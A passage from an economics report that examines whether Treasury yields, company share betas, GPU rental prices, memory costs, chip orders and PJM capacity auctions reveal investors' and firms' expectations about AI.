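Over 30 releases, these changes would lower expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 2.93 points. Expected growth of 2% would fall to about 0.5%. Alternatively, investors must have started with at least a 2.93% chance of an extreme outcome in every year more than a decade ahead. Neither seems believable, and investors who learn from experience should stop being surprised in the same direction every time. The ten-year yield also ended 2025 about half a point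 higher than when ChatGPT came out, so if every release really lowered it by 0.1 points, other news must have raised it by about 3.5 points.

Extinction or abundance would make ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries equally worthless, so a change only in the chance of these outcomes would leave the bonds' relative price unchanged. But ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to protected ones at maturities of about nine years and longer. A lower chance of extreme outcomes therefore cannot fully explain the change in yields. The shift in relative price also suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

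### Open-weight releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The two effects roughly cancel, so the large cumulative fall is no longer a puzzle. The difference between the groups is the most reliable finding, because in some tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

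Neither distance from the frontier nor the lab's country explains the pattern, although open-weight models usually trail the frontier and many come from Chinese labs. Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both types of release. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that made general AI seem closer and those that made it seem further away, which conflicts with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi (2026). That result weakened but persisted when they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Dividing a few dozen events by license, country, quality and forecast will often produce one division that appears to matter, so both splits need testing on new releases.

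If the difference between open and closed releases is real, it suggests investors care about who gains from AI. A closed model mostly enriches its developer and the companies that sell access to it, while an open one gives many firms a cheap tool that they may borrow to adopt. Zhao's finding that companies using AI gained value after DeepSeek released R1 is consistent with this, though it covers only one release.

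### Why good AI news might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations besides lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Each makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Investors expect lower growth | Forecasts of total consumption fall after impressive releases |
| Investors see extinction or abundance as less likely | The relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries stays the same |
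| Wealth shifts between households | Households without shares expect to consume less while the economy grows faster |
| Savings glut | Yields fall most when shareholders gain most, even if everyone expects to consume more |
| Better public finances | Treasuries become safer relative to other top-rated bonds |

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI shifts wealth between households. People who own risky assets get richer, while those who determine the price of safe bonds gain little and may lose wages. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise instead. Households compete to accumulate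 wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether yields should rise or fall.

The savings-glut explanation comes from the economist Ricardo Caballero. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so if an AI boom mostly benefits them, total saving rises and pushes interest rates down. Low rates then help keep share prices and AI investment high. Unlike Maresca's explanation, it does not require anyone to become poorer.

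Both explanations involve gains for shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's stock around the releases, but this is only weak evidence against the explanations. The S&P 500 moves by about 1% on an ordinary day, so an average gain of 2% over a 60-day window could easily go undetected. Björkegren's result fits these explanations better than it fits the one about public finances, because faster growth should raise tax revenue whether the model behind it is open or closed.

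Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that Treasury investors are in effect betting on growth. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they calculate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth would raise revenue more than spending. An extra 0.1 points a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 points, though the article elsewhere gives 1.01 points. With either figure, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points to explain the 0.09-point fall in yields that the article reports around model releases. That is much easier to believe than the large cuts in expected growth that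 the simple model requires.

This explanation depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

The bond data give the fiscal explanation mixed support. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in its price. That insurance pays out on default, though, so its price is a poor measure of the risk that the government lets inflation erode its debt. Long-run inflation expectations do seem to have fallen around the releases that made AI seem closer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron would expect. But yields on inflation-protected Treasuries fell too, which lower expected inflation cannot explain. Corporate yields also fell, so the gap between corporate and government bond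 yields did not widen, as it should have if only Treasuries had become safer.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around releases that made AI seem further away. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match humans before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. That forecast has been above 95% since late 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

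Even a small fall in Treasury yields affects capex. Based on the user costs at the start of this report, lowering the required return by 0.1 percentage points cuts the yearly cost of a data-center building by about 0.7% and raises desired capital by about 1%. An analyst who uses Treasury yields as an outside source of variation in financing costs will therefore also pick up some of the effect of AI news.

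### Yields in 2026

Long-term yields have risen since the sample ended, even though labs have continued to release better models. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that in May the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, and that analysts blamed inflation fears, AI borrowing and changing expectations for the Federal Reserve. By then, technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt worldwide in 2026.

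Heavy borrowing can raise yields even if growth forecasts don't change. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, point out that AI companies are adding to the supply of long-term debt, and investors want a higher yield to hold more of it. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that this effect is limited because the yield gap between many hyperscalers' bonds and Treasuries has widened, so the two compete less directly. Standard investment theory also predicts higher rates after good AI news, since companies want to build more.

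PIMCO, a bond manager with an interest in selling bonds, argues that AI could still lower rates over the medium term by increasing precautionary saving and improving public finances. The rise in yields in 2026 matches the direction Chow and colleagues predicted for an economy expecting rapid growth, but inflation, policy and borrowing are enough to explain it. A change over many months is much harder to attribute to a particular cause than a change around a known date.

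### Share sensitivity to AI use and later capex

Bond yields cannot show which companies respond to AI by investing more. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) mainly study hiring, but they also test whether companies whose shares move with AI use later spend more. They combine weekly growth in tokens, spending and daily users on OpenRouter into an index of AI use. For each listed US company, they regress 26 weeks of share returns on this index and on the market's return. The coefficient on the index is the company's AI beta. A company with a high AI beta tends to beat the market in weeks when AI use grows quickly.

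Companies with higher betas on September 26, 2025 had higher capex growth in the three fiscal quarters they completed between October 2025 and June 2026. Compared with the same quarters a year earlier, growth was about 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in beta, after controlling for industry, size, sales growth and other characteristics. A separate beta for AI agents, which call software tools to carry out tasks, added no predictive power once the analysis included the general beta. Neither beta predicted research and development spending with these controls.

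Capex in those quarters cannot have caused the earlier share returns, but companies announce spending plans months ahead, and investors may have been reacting to the plans. The bigger problem is that the index measures current AI use. When use jumps, shares in AI suppliers rise partly because the suppliers are already selling more, and suppliers with full order books expand. The correlation therefore fits a current-demand shock at least as well as a change in expectations. It also fits a financing explanation, in which a higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money.

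The study also provides little evidence about hyperscalers because its regression gives equal weight to 1,323 companies. A firm that doubles a $10 million budget counts as much as one that doubles a $100 billion budget. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and 26 weekly returns give only a rough estimate of each beta. Errors of this kind usually weaken a measured relationship, so the true one may be stronger.

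Isolating expectations would require an index that moves with forecasts of AI use while current use stays the same. Model releases are an obvious candidate, but Nvidia's shares showed no clear response to them, so betas based on releases would probably be even less precise.

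## Chip orders, GPU rental prices and the cost of memory

Spending on AI equipment is price times quantity. Stronger demand for computing raises both, while easier supply raises the quantity and lowers the price. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies can buy or rent by the hour, and outsiders have been able to follow the rental price since 2023. Economists have spent decades separating supply from demand in the oil market, and some of their methods work for GPUs.

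### Kilian's decomposition of the oil market

The standard example is Lutz Kilian's 2009 paper *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*. Kilian used monthly data from 1973 to 2007 on world oil production, the real price of oil and world economic activity, which he measured by the cost of shipping dry bulk cargo such as grain and coal. He used a vector autoregression to predict each series from the previous two years of all three, and treated the prediction errors as surprises.

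Kilian separated the surprises using two assumptions about timing. Oil producers do not adjust output to demand within the same month, so any surprise in production is a supply shock. Events specific to the oil market take more than a month to affect the world economy, so any surprise in activity that is not due to production is a shock to general demand. The rest of the price surprise is demand specific to oil, which Kilian interpreted mainly as precautionary buying by people who fear a shortage.

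He found that supply disruptions had small and short-lived effects on the oil price. The long rise after 2003 came mostly from general demand, and precautionary demand caused sharp, immediate jumps. Precautionary demand is the closest thing in the oil market to an expectation shock, because it comes from beliefs about later years but raises today's price.

A version of Kilian's oil market model for computing would use installed GPU capacity, the number of tokens that AI models process, and the GPU rental price. Token counts leave out the computing that labs use to train models, so a jump in training would look like precautionary buying. GPU rental prices also go back only about 40 months, too few to estimate the 72 coefficients on past values in each of the model's equations.

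### Sign restrictions and the elasticity of supply

Sign restrictions need no assumption about timing. Let η be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises 1%, and let ε again be the elasticity of demand. In percentage changes,

quantity = η·price + s

quantity = −ε·price + d

where s and d are the shifts in supply and demand. The analyst assumes only that η and ε are positive, tries many values, and keeps every combination that fits the data.

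Suppose the quantity rises 40% and the price 10%. If η is 1, the higher price accounts for 10 points of the increase in quantity, and a shift in the supply curve accounts for the other 30. If η is 4, the price accounts for all 40 points and supply did not shift. The table shows the remaining results, calculated with ε at 0.7, which is close to the estimate by Zhang and colleagues for AI models.

| Supply elasticity (η) | Shift in supply | Quantity rise due to demand | Quantity rise due to supply |
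|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 points | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 points | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 points | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | −20 points | 42 | −2 |

All five rows satisfy the sign restrictions, so demand could account for anywhere from none of the rise to more than all of it. The signs do show that the demand curve shifted outward by at least 40 points, because buyers bought 40% more at a higher price. Narrowing the range further requires outside evidence about η.

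Kilian and Daniel Murphy (2012) capped the monthly elasticity of oil supply at 0.026, based on what happened when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The oil price jumped about 45% that month, and other producers raised output by only about 1%. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton (2019) considered that cap too strict. By allowing higher values, they found from the same data that supply disruptions had mattered more than Kilian had thought.

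The GPU market had a rough equivalent of the August 1990 oil shock when people began mining a cryptocurrency called Pearl on cheap GPUs. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) reports that miners took about 740 of the roughly 2,000 budget machines on Vast.ai, an online rental marketplace. The share of machines in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and the median price rose 38%.

The study reports an elasticity of about one because it divides a 37-point rise in use by a 38% rise in price. The calculation should use the percentage increase in machines rented, which is 65%, so the elasticity is about 1.7. Prices for data-center GPUs, which miners mostly ignored, rose 15% over the same period, presumably because of AI. Subtracting that 15% leaves a 23% price rise due to mining and an elasticity of up to 2.8. In the example above, the supply shift would be 23 points with an elasticity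 of 1.7 and 12 points with an elasticity of 2.8.

Those estimates apply to a market where 43% of the machines had been idle. Once 94% are in use, renters can take only the remaining 6%, whatever the price, so the elasticity drops toward zero until new machines arrive.

### What the rental indexes measure

In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis introduces an index of one-year rental contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022. The firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and renters each month. It also sells its data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from an active market. Its second index, explained in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, averages hourly prices across the market and gives hyperscalers more weight than smaller cloud companies.

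Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract index rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, while the composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. Posted prices probably explain the difference. Carmen Li, who runs the data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that smaller clouds had raised their on-demand prices by 15–20% since January, while the hyperscalers' prices for older chips had barely moved.

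Posted prices can also be far above what renters pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $6.88 for the same chip on demand and $5.97 if the customer reserved a block of time. IntuitionLabs found that the reserved rate had risen 15% since August.

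*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but the listings change every month, and the group includes data-center chips and a gaming card. Ornn, a data company, records completed transactions instead.

| Index | What it records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Surveyed contract prices for the H100 | Covers one chip and one contract length |
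| SemiAnalysis, composite | Weighted average of market prices | Hardly moved during a severe shortage |
| Sarı | Posted prices, by chip generation | Listings change from month to month |
| Ornn | Completed transactions | Most GPU rentals by value are long contracts negotiated in private |

### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract fell by about 43% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, from roughly $3 to $1.70. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year, or more than fivefold in two years. Since the price fell while the quantity rose, supply must have grown faster than demand. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.7, a 43% price cut raises use by only about half, so demand at a given price must also have grown about 3.6-fold.

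Prices then rose along with quantities. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the stock of computing would have increased by about 41% between October 2025 and March 2026, while the contract price rose 38%. A supply elasticity of 1 would mean that supply barely shifted, and an elasticity of 1.7 would mean that it shrank. An elasticity near zero is more realistic, because SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs had sold out by February. In that case, the additional computing came from chips that companies had ordered earlier, and demand grew by about 68%.

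SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to programming agents, video generation and AI labs with fresh capital, which are mostly current uses. But the share prices of smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius were near their lowest level in 6 to 12 months, even though scarcity was raising their profits. This suggests that investors expected the shortage to end.

Ornn's index for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, shows how much further prices rose.

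| Date in 2026 | B200 rental price per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| About six weeks later | $4.95 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| November 8 (peak) | About $9.95 |
| Late November | $9.07 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

The spring figures come from a blog post by the investor Tunguz, where he reports that every major model release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump in the B200 price. Labs release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release. If the pattern is real, it is consistent with current demand, because people start using a new model at once. The early September and December prices are from CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which estimates that a cloud company can now recover the cost of a chip in about nine months.

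A company that can earn back its money in nine months needs to believe only that the shortage will last that long. It can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it without having any opinion about AI in 2030, so high capex is not necessarily evidence of long-term expectations. The nine-month estimate seems to leave out the building and much of the other equipment, whose costs take longer to recover.

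The fall since early November is harder to interpret. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note to clients reporting that SpaceX, which now rents out computing on a large scale, cut the rental price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. According to the note, Anthropic also decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips, an older model.

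Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in high rental prices, but both accounts can be right. Small customers had been paying more than large ones because GPUs were scarce, and the price cuts removed that difference. The cuts could reflect extra supply as easily as weaker demand, since SpaceX is due to install a new generation of chips in 2027.

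### Token prices

While GPU rents rose in 2026, the price of using AI models fell. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token dropped 39% from October to November. Customers used 79% more tokens but spent only 8% more, after spending had risen 40% the month before.

Falling prices and rising use mean that supply shifted outward by more than demand did. If the elasticity of demand is 0.7, the lower price explains a 41% rise in use and demand grew by another 27%. If the elasticity is about 1.2, the lower price explains the whole rise in use and demand did not grow. The price is an average weighted by use, so it falls when customers move to cheaper models even if no seller changes a price. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a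 price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Labs were therefore paying more for computing while charging less for what they made with it. Better software can explain this, since a lab that gets twice as many tokens from each GPU can halve its price per token without earning less from each GPU. Otherwise, labs must be renting GPUs for reasons other than current sales, such as training future models or keeping customers until rivals give up. Price data do not show whether labs are acting on expectations, as in the first case, or on strategy, as in the second.

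Growth in AI spending may also be slowing among the businesses that use AI most. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that their spending growth was slowing fastest because cheap models now do much of the work. Ramp sees only its own customers' payments, but the slowdown gives reason to doubt that cheaper tokens will bring in enough revenue to pay for more data centers.

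### Spot prices and long contracts

Comparing spot and contract prices, as in the example at the start of this report, should separate current demand from expected demand, but it would have failed in the winter of 2025–26 because providers of on-demand GPUs seldom change their prices. On-demand H100 prices stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 from October to January, then the chips sold out, while contract prices rose by more than a third. The flat spot price and rising contract price would have suggested higher expectations, even though on-demand chips were already scarce. SemiAnalysis recommends tracking demand in this part of the market by the share of machines in use rather than by price.

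According to Tunguz's figures, the H200's spot price rose about 55% in six weeks of spring 2026, while SemiAnalysis reported that one-year H100 contract prices rose 15–20% a month. Spot prices were probably rising faster, which suggests current scarcity.

Some customers did pay to secure GPUs for future use. Silicon Data builds a forward curve, an estimate of future on-demand prices, from the rates on contracts of different lengths. If a one-year contract costs $2.00 an hour and a two-year contract costs $1.80, the second year must cost about $1.60. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 Silicon Data found long contracts were sometimes more expensive than on-demand rental because some customers wanted guaranteed hardware. SemiAnalysis heard of renters extending contracts for H100s, by then an old chip, until 2028. These customers resemble Kilian's precautionary oil buyers.

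By October, long contracts were much cheaper than short ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly revenue per megawatt of data-center capacity in deals by CoreWeave, SpaceX, IREN and Nscale, which all rent out computing.

| Commitment | Deal | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million |
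| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.5 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

If computing earns $40 million per megawatt in the first year and a five-year contract pays an average of $18.5 million a year, the remaining four years must average about $13 million. On this reading, the market expects rents to fall by about two thirds. The comparison exaggerates the expected fall because IREN signed its Microsoft contract in late 2025, before most of the rise in rents, and because cloud companies accept less for a long contract that they can borrow cheaply against.

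Even a correct forward curve would mix expected demand with expected supply. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* notes that forward prices below the spot price could reflect new chips and data centers coming online or weaker demand. A particular chip, unlike a barrel of oil, also loses value as better ones appear, so its rent should fall even during an AI boom.

SpaceX offered Anthropic's old H200s for rent in early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a current price of $6.53. This is a rare public price for future delivery. The 23% discount might reflect an expected fall in rents, or just the size of the block, since large customers had until recently paid 20–35% less than small ones for Blackwell chips.

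A futures market would give cleaner prices. The exchange operator CME Group hoped to launch GPU rental futures in early October 2026 but did not have regulatory approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*).

### Orders and shipments under rationing

When buyers want more chips than suppliers can make, purchases equal what suppliers deliver. If hyperscalers want 150 chips and then, after good news about AI, 200, but Nvidia can ship only 100, the data show 100 both times. Capex does not reflect changes in expectations until the shortage ends. The effects of the news appear elsewhere, such as in waiting times and contract terms. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that renters had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September, and that AI labs were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of four years or longer.

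Nvidia's revenue rose from $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $68 billion in the next and $82 billion in the one after. One would expect such steady growth from a company selling everything its suppliers can make. For several years the bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. By 2026 SemiAnalysis also reported shortages of memory and of TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers. Shipments in those years are therefore largely a measure of how fast TSMC could build rather than of demand.

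Late deliveries can move capex in the same way. Microsoft's shortfall in the September 2026 quarter was about $5 billion, the same as the cut to its plan for the year. Chittum reports that the company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the December quarter, so it apparently does not plan to catch up before 2027. Capex would then look slightly weak in late 2026 and slightly strong in early 2027 because delivery dates changed.

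Rationing also distorts orders, even though supply does not limit them. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips, the supplier can make 500, and it divides them in proportion to orders. Each company can then try to get a larger share by ordering 200. If all of them do, each still receives 50, and orders total 2,000 chips when the companies need only 1,000. When the supplier's output reaches 1,000, the companies cancel the rest and orders fall by half, though their needs have not changed. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this in 1997 as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than sales at each step up a supply chain. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after customers who had ordered too much network equipment stopped buying.

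Nvidia reduces the problem by choosing who gets its chips, but it has to forecast demand from its customers' plans. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from about $50 billion in October 2025 to about $95 billion three months later, while revenue rose 19%. These commitments are more informative than a customer's order because Nvidia would lose money if its forecast were wrong. But higher memory prices and longer waiting times also raise the commitments. Some customers' orders also depend on Nvidia's own guarantees, which CFi.CN puts at up to $118 billion.

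In September 2026 there was little sign of unsold chips at the manufacturers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, calculated that TSMC held about two and a half days' worth of finished goods and Nvidia about a month's. Buyers had the hardware, and loan agreements forbid three of them, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. A surplus is therefore likely to reach the market as cheaper rentals rather than second-hand chips.

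Signs of a surplus appeared two months later. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they could use.

This matters for identifying expectations because renters may have been hoarding GPUs. Kilian and Murphy (2014) added oil inventories to the original model because people who expect a shortage store oil, while people who need more oil now use up stocks. Nobody can store an hour of computing, but a company can keep renting a machine it does not need. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them up even after price increases. If many of those machines were idle, part of the spring price increase came from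 fear of future scarcity, and the startups now subletting servers are reversing that part of the increase. Measuring this effect would require data on how busy rented GPUs are, which cloud companies have but rarely publish.

### Memory prices and real spending

Memory chips became much more expensive from 2025, so some of the growth in capex bought no additional equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. If memory makes up 10% of a server's cost and its price rises fivefold, the server costs 40% more. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result. This reduced the supply of rental computing and pushed rental prices up further.

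Economists adjust spending for price changes by dividing it by a deflator, an index of what the same goods cost over time. No public deflator covers AI servers well, but two hyperscalers have given partial figures on the effect of higher prices. In April 2026 Meta raised its capex range for the year by $10 billion and attributed most of the increase to higher component prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its original $190 billion plan to the same cause.

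Microsoft reported about $118 billion of capex in calendar 2025, so the plan was an increase of $72 billion, or 61%. Without the higher component prices, the plan would have been $165 billion, an increase of 40%. Price therefore accounts for roughly $25 billion of the increase and volume for roughly $47 billion. Prices were 15% higher across the whole plan, and if the same was true of the September quarter, the reported 30% growth in capex was only 13% in real terms. It is unclear which earlier prices Microsoft used for comparison, and if 2025 prices were already high, the true price effect is larger.

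Equipment prices can also affect capex forecasts. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce now expects capex at nine cloud companies to grow 60% in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 50%. The revision raises forecast 2027 spending by 6.7%, and equipment prices 7% higher than TrendForce had assumed would be enough to account for that increase.

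AI demand helped cause the price effect, so not all of it should be treated as a supply shock. Memory makers have moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to AI processors, which leaves less capacity for other memory. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory. If higher expectations for AI raise memory prices, an analyst who removes the price effect from capex also removes part of the expectation signal. For the same reason, the price of memory is a poor instrument for the cost of servers.

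Companies can also spend earlier when they expect prices to rise, as the user-cost examples showed. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they thought it would soon cost more, which tightened supply and raised prices again.

Higher server prices do not necessarily make computing more expensive. If a new server costs 20% more than the old one and does twice the work, the price per unit of computing falls by 40%. If Microsoft spent its whole plan on such servers, the 61% increase in dollars would mean about 2.7 times as much computing. The plan therefore represents growth of 61% in dollars, 40% at constant component prices or about 170% in computing.

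Dollar spending is the most useful of these measures for judging expected returns, because a company has to earn the user cost on every dollar it spends. But Microsoft's additional $25 billion is evidence of higher expectations only if the company knew the new prices before it committed to its buildings and customers.

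## Power contracts and the PJM capacity auctions

Power contracts often last 10 to 20 years, much longer than chip orders. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from an 835-megawatt (MW) reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. A company that wanted only to serve this year's customers would have little reason to sign such a contract, so power commitments should reveal more than chip purchases do about what companies expect in the 2030s. Investors seem to think power demand depends on AI, since power producers' shares fell as far as Nvidia's in the DeepSeek sell-off.

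People use "power demand from AI" to mean anything from a form sent to a utility to a contract worth billions of dollars, and these are very different as evidence of what companies expect.

### What it costs to walk away

An interconnection request is an application to a utility for a grid connection. A 2025 Texas law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 for large customers, which works out to $200 per MW for a 500 MW campus. A turbine reservation is a deposit that holds a place in a manufacturer's queue for gas turbines. If the deposit is 5% of a plant that costs $2 million per MW, the buyer risks $100,000 per MW, or less if someone else will take over the slot.

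Capacity payments pay power plants to be available during the hours of highest demand. At the latest PJM price of $325 per MW per day, capacity costs about $119,000 per MW a year. In a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output at a set price for many years. If the company no longer needs the power, it can resell it and lose only the gap between the contract price and the market price. One MW running around the clock uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so if the market price is $20 per megawatt-hour below the contract price, a company that stops needing the power with ten years left on the contract loses about $1.75 million per MW.

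Let V be the value of having the power if the company turns out to need it, c the loss if it does not, and p the chance that it will. Making the commitment pays when p·V is greater than (1 − p)·c, or

p > c/(c + V)

The table assumes that V is $1 million per MW.

| Commitment | Loss from walking away, per MW | Lowest chance of needing the power that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | $200 | 0.02% |
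| Turbine reservation | $100,000 | 9% |
| One year of capacity payments | $119,000 | 11% |
| Power purchase agreement with ten years left | $1.75 million | 64% |

Capacity payments are a weaker signal of expectations than their size suggests, because a data center usually pays them only after it opens. A developer whose project never opens pays none, even if its request led the grid operator to buy capacity.

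The threshold for a power purchase agreement is also lower than it looks. The cheapest five-year computing contract in the previous section brings in $9.7 million per MW a year, so V may be much more than $1 million. At $5 million, a 26% chance of needing the power is enough. A company that signed before power became expensive may also lose nothing by leaving the contract. Wholesale power costs in PJM rose 46% in 2026, to $56.7 billion by late August (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Grid connections are also scarce, so a company may sign partly to keep a site from its rivals.

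### How the PJM auction works

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It normally buys capacity at auction three years ahead, but it held the last two auctions only about two years ahead.

PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand. For June 2028 to May 2029 the forecast was 165,954 MW, and PJM multiplied it by 0.9401 to get a requirement of 156,013 MW. The multiplier adds a 20% reserve, then adjusts for what plants would probably deliver in an emergency, which averages about 78% of their rated output. Plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first, up to a demand curve that it sets, and pays every plant it accepts the same price.

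Data centers do not bid in the capacity auctions, so the demand side is PJM's forecast. A high price is evidence that PJM expects a lot of demand, but only indirect evidence of what any technology company expects.

PJM held its latest auction in July 2026. Its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the price as $325 per MW-day, the maximum under a temporary cap. Even with the capacity that some utilities supply for themselves, PJM was 6,831 MW short of its requirement. The previous auction, in December 2025, fell 6,517 MW short.

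### Price cap and shortfall

The cap resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro. PJM estimates what the price would have been without the cap, assuming that plant owners had made the same offers.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Price without the cap, most of PJM | Total bill | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
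| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Between the last two auctions, the capped price fell by 2.5% while the estimated uncapped price rose by 4.7%. If PJM had forecast another 5,000 MW of data centers, the price and the bill would have been the same.

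The uncapped price is not a good measure of demand either. Removing the cap would have raised the total bill by about 81%, to $29.7 billion, and added only 77 MW of capacity. Owners had already offered nearly everything they had, and most of what PJM turned down was winter-only wind power that it could not match with summer capacity. When supply is this inflexible, the price depends on PJM's demand curve, and with a shortage this large, the $554.72 price is probably the top of that curve.

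The shortfall in megawatts therefore provides the information that the price normally would. If supply is fixed, each extra MW in the requirement adds one MW to the shortfall, much as unfilled chip orders grow when Nvidia is sold out. But the requirement can also change for reasons unrelated to demand. It rose by 3,613 MW between the two auctions, but only about 1,290 MW of that came from a higher load forecast. The rest came from the multiplier, which rose because PJM now counts the average plant at a slightly higher share of its rated output. The same change raised supply on paper, so the two increases largely cancel in the shortfall.

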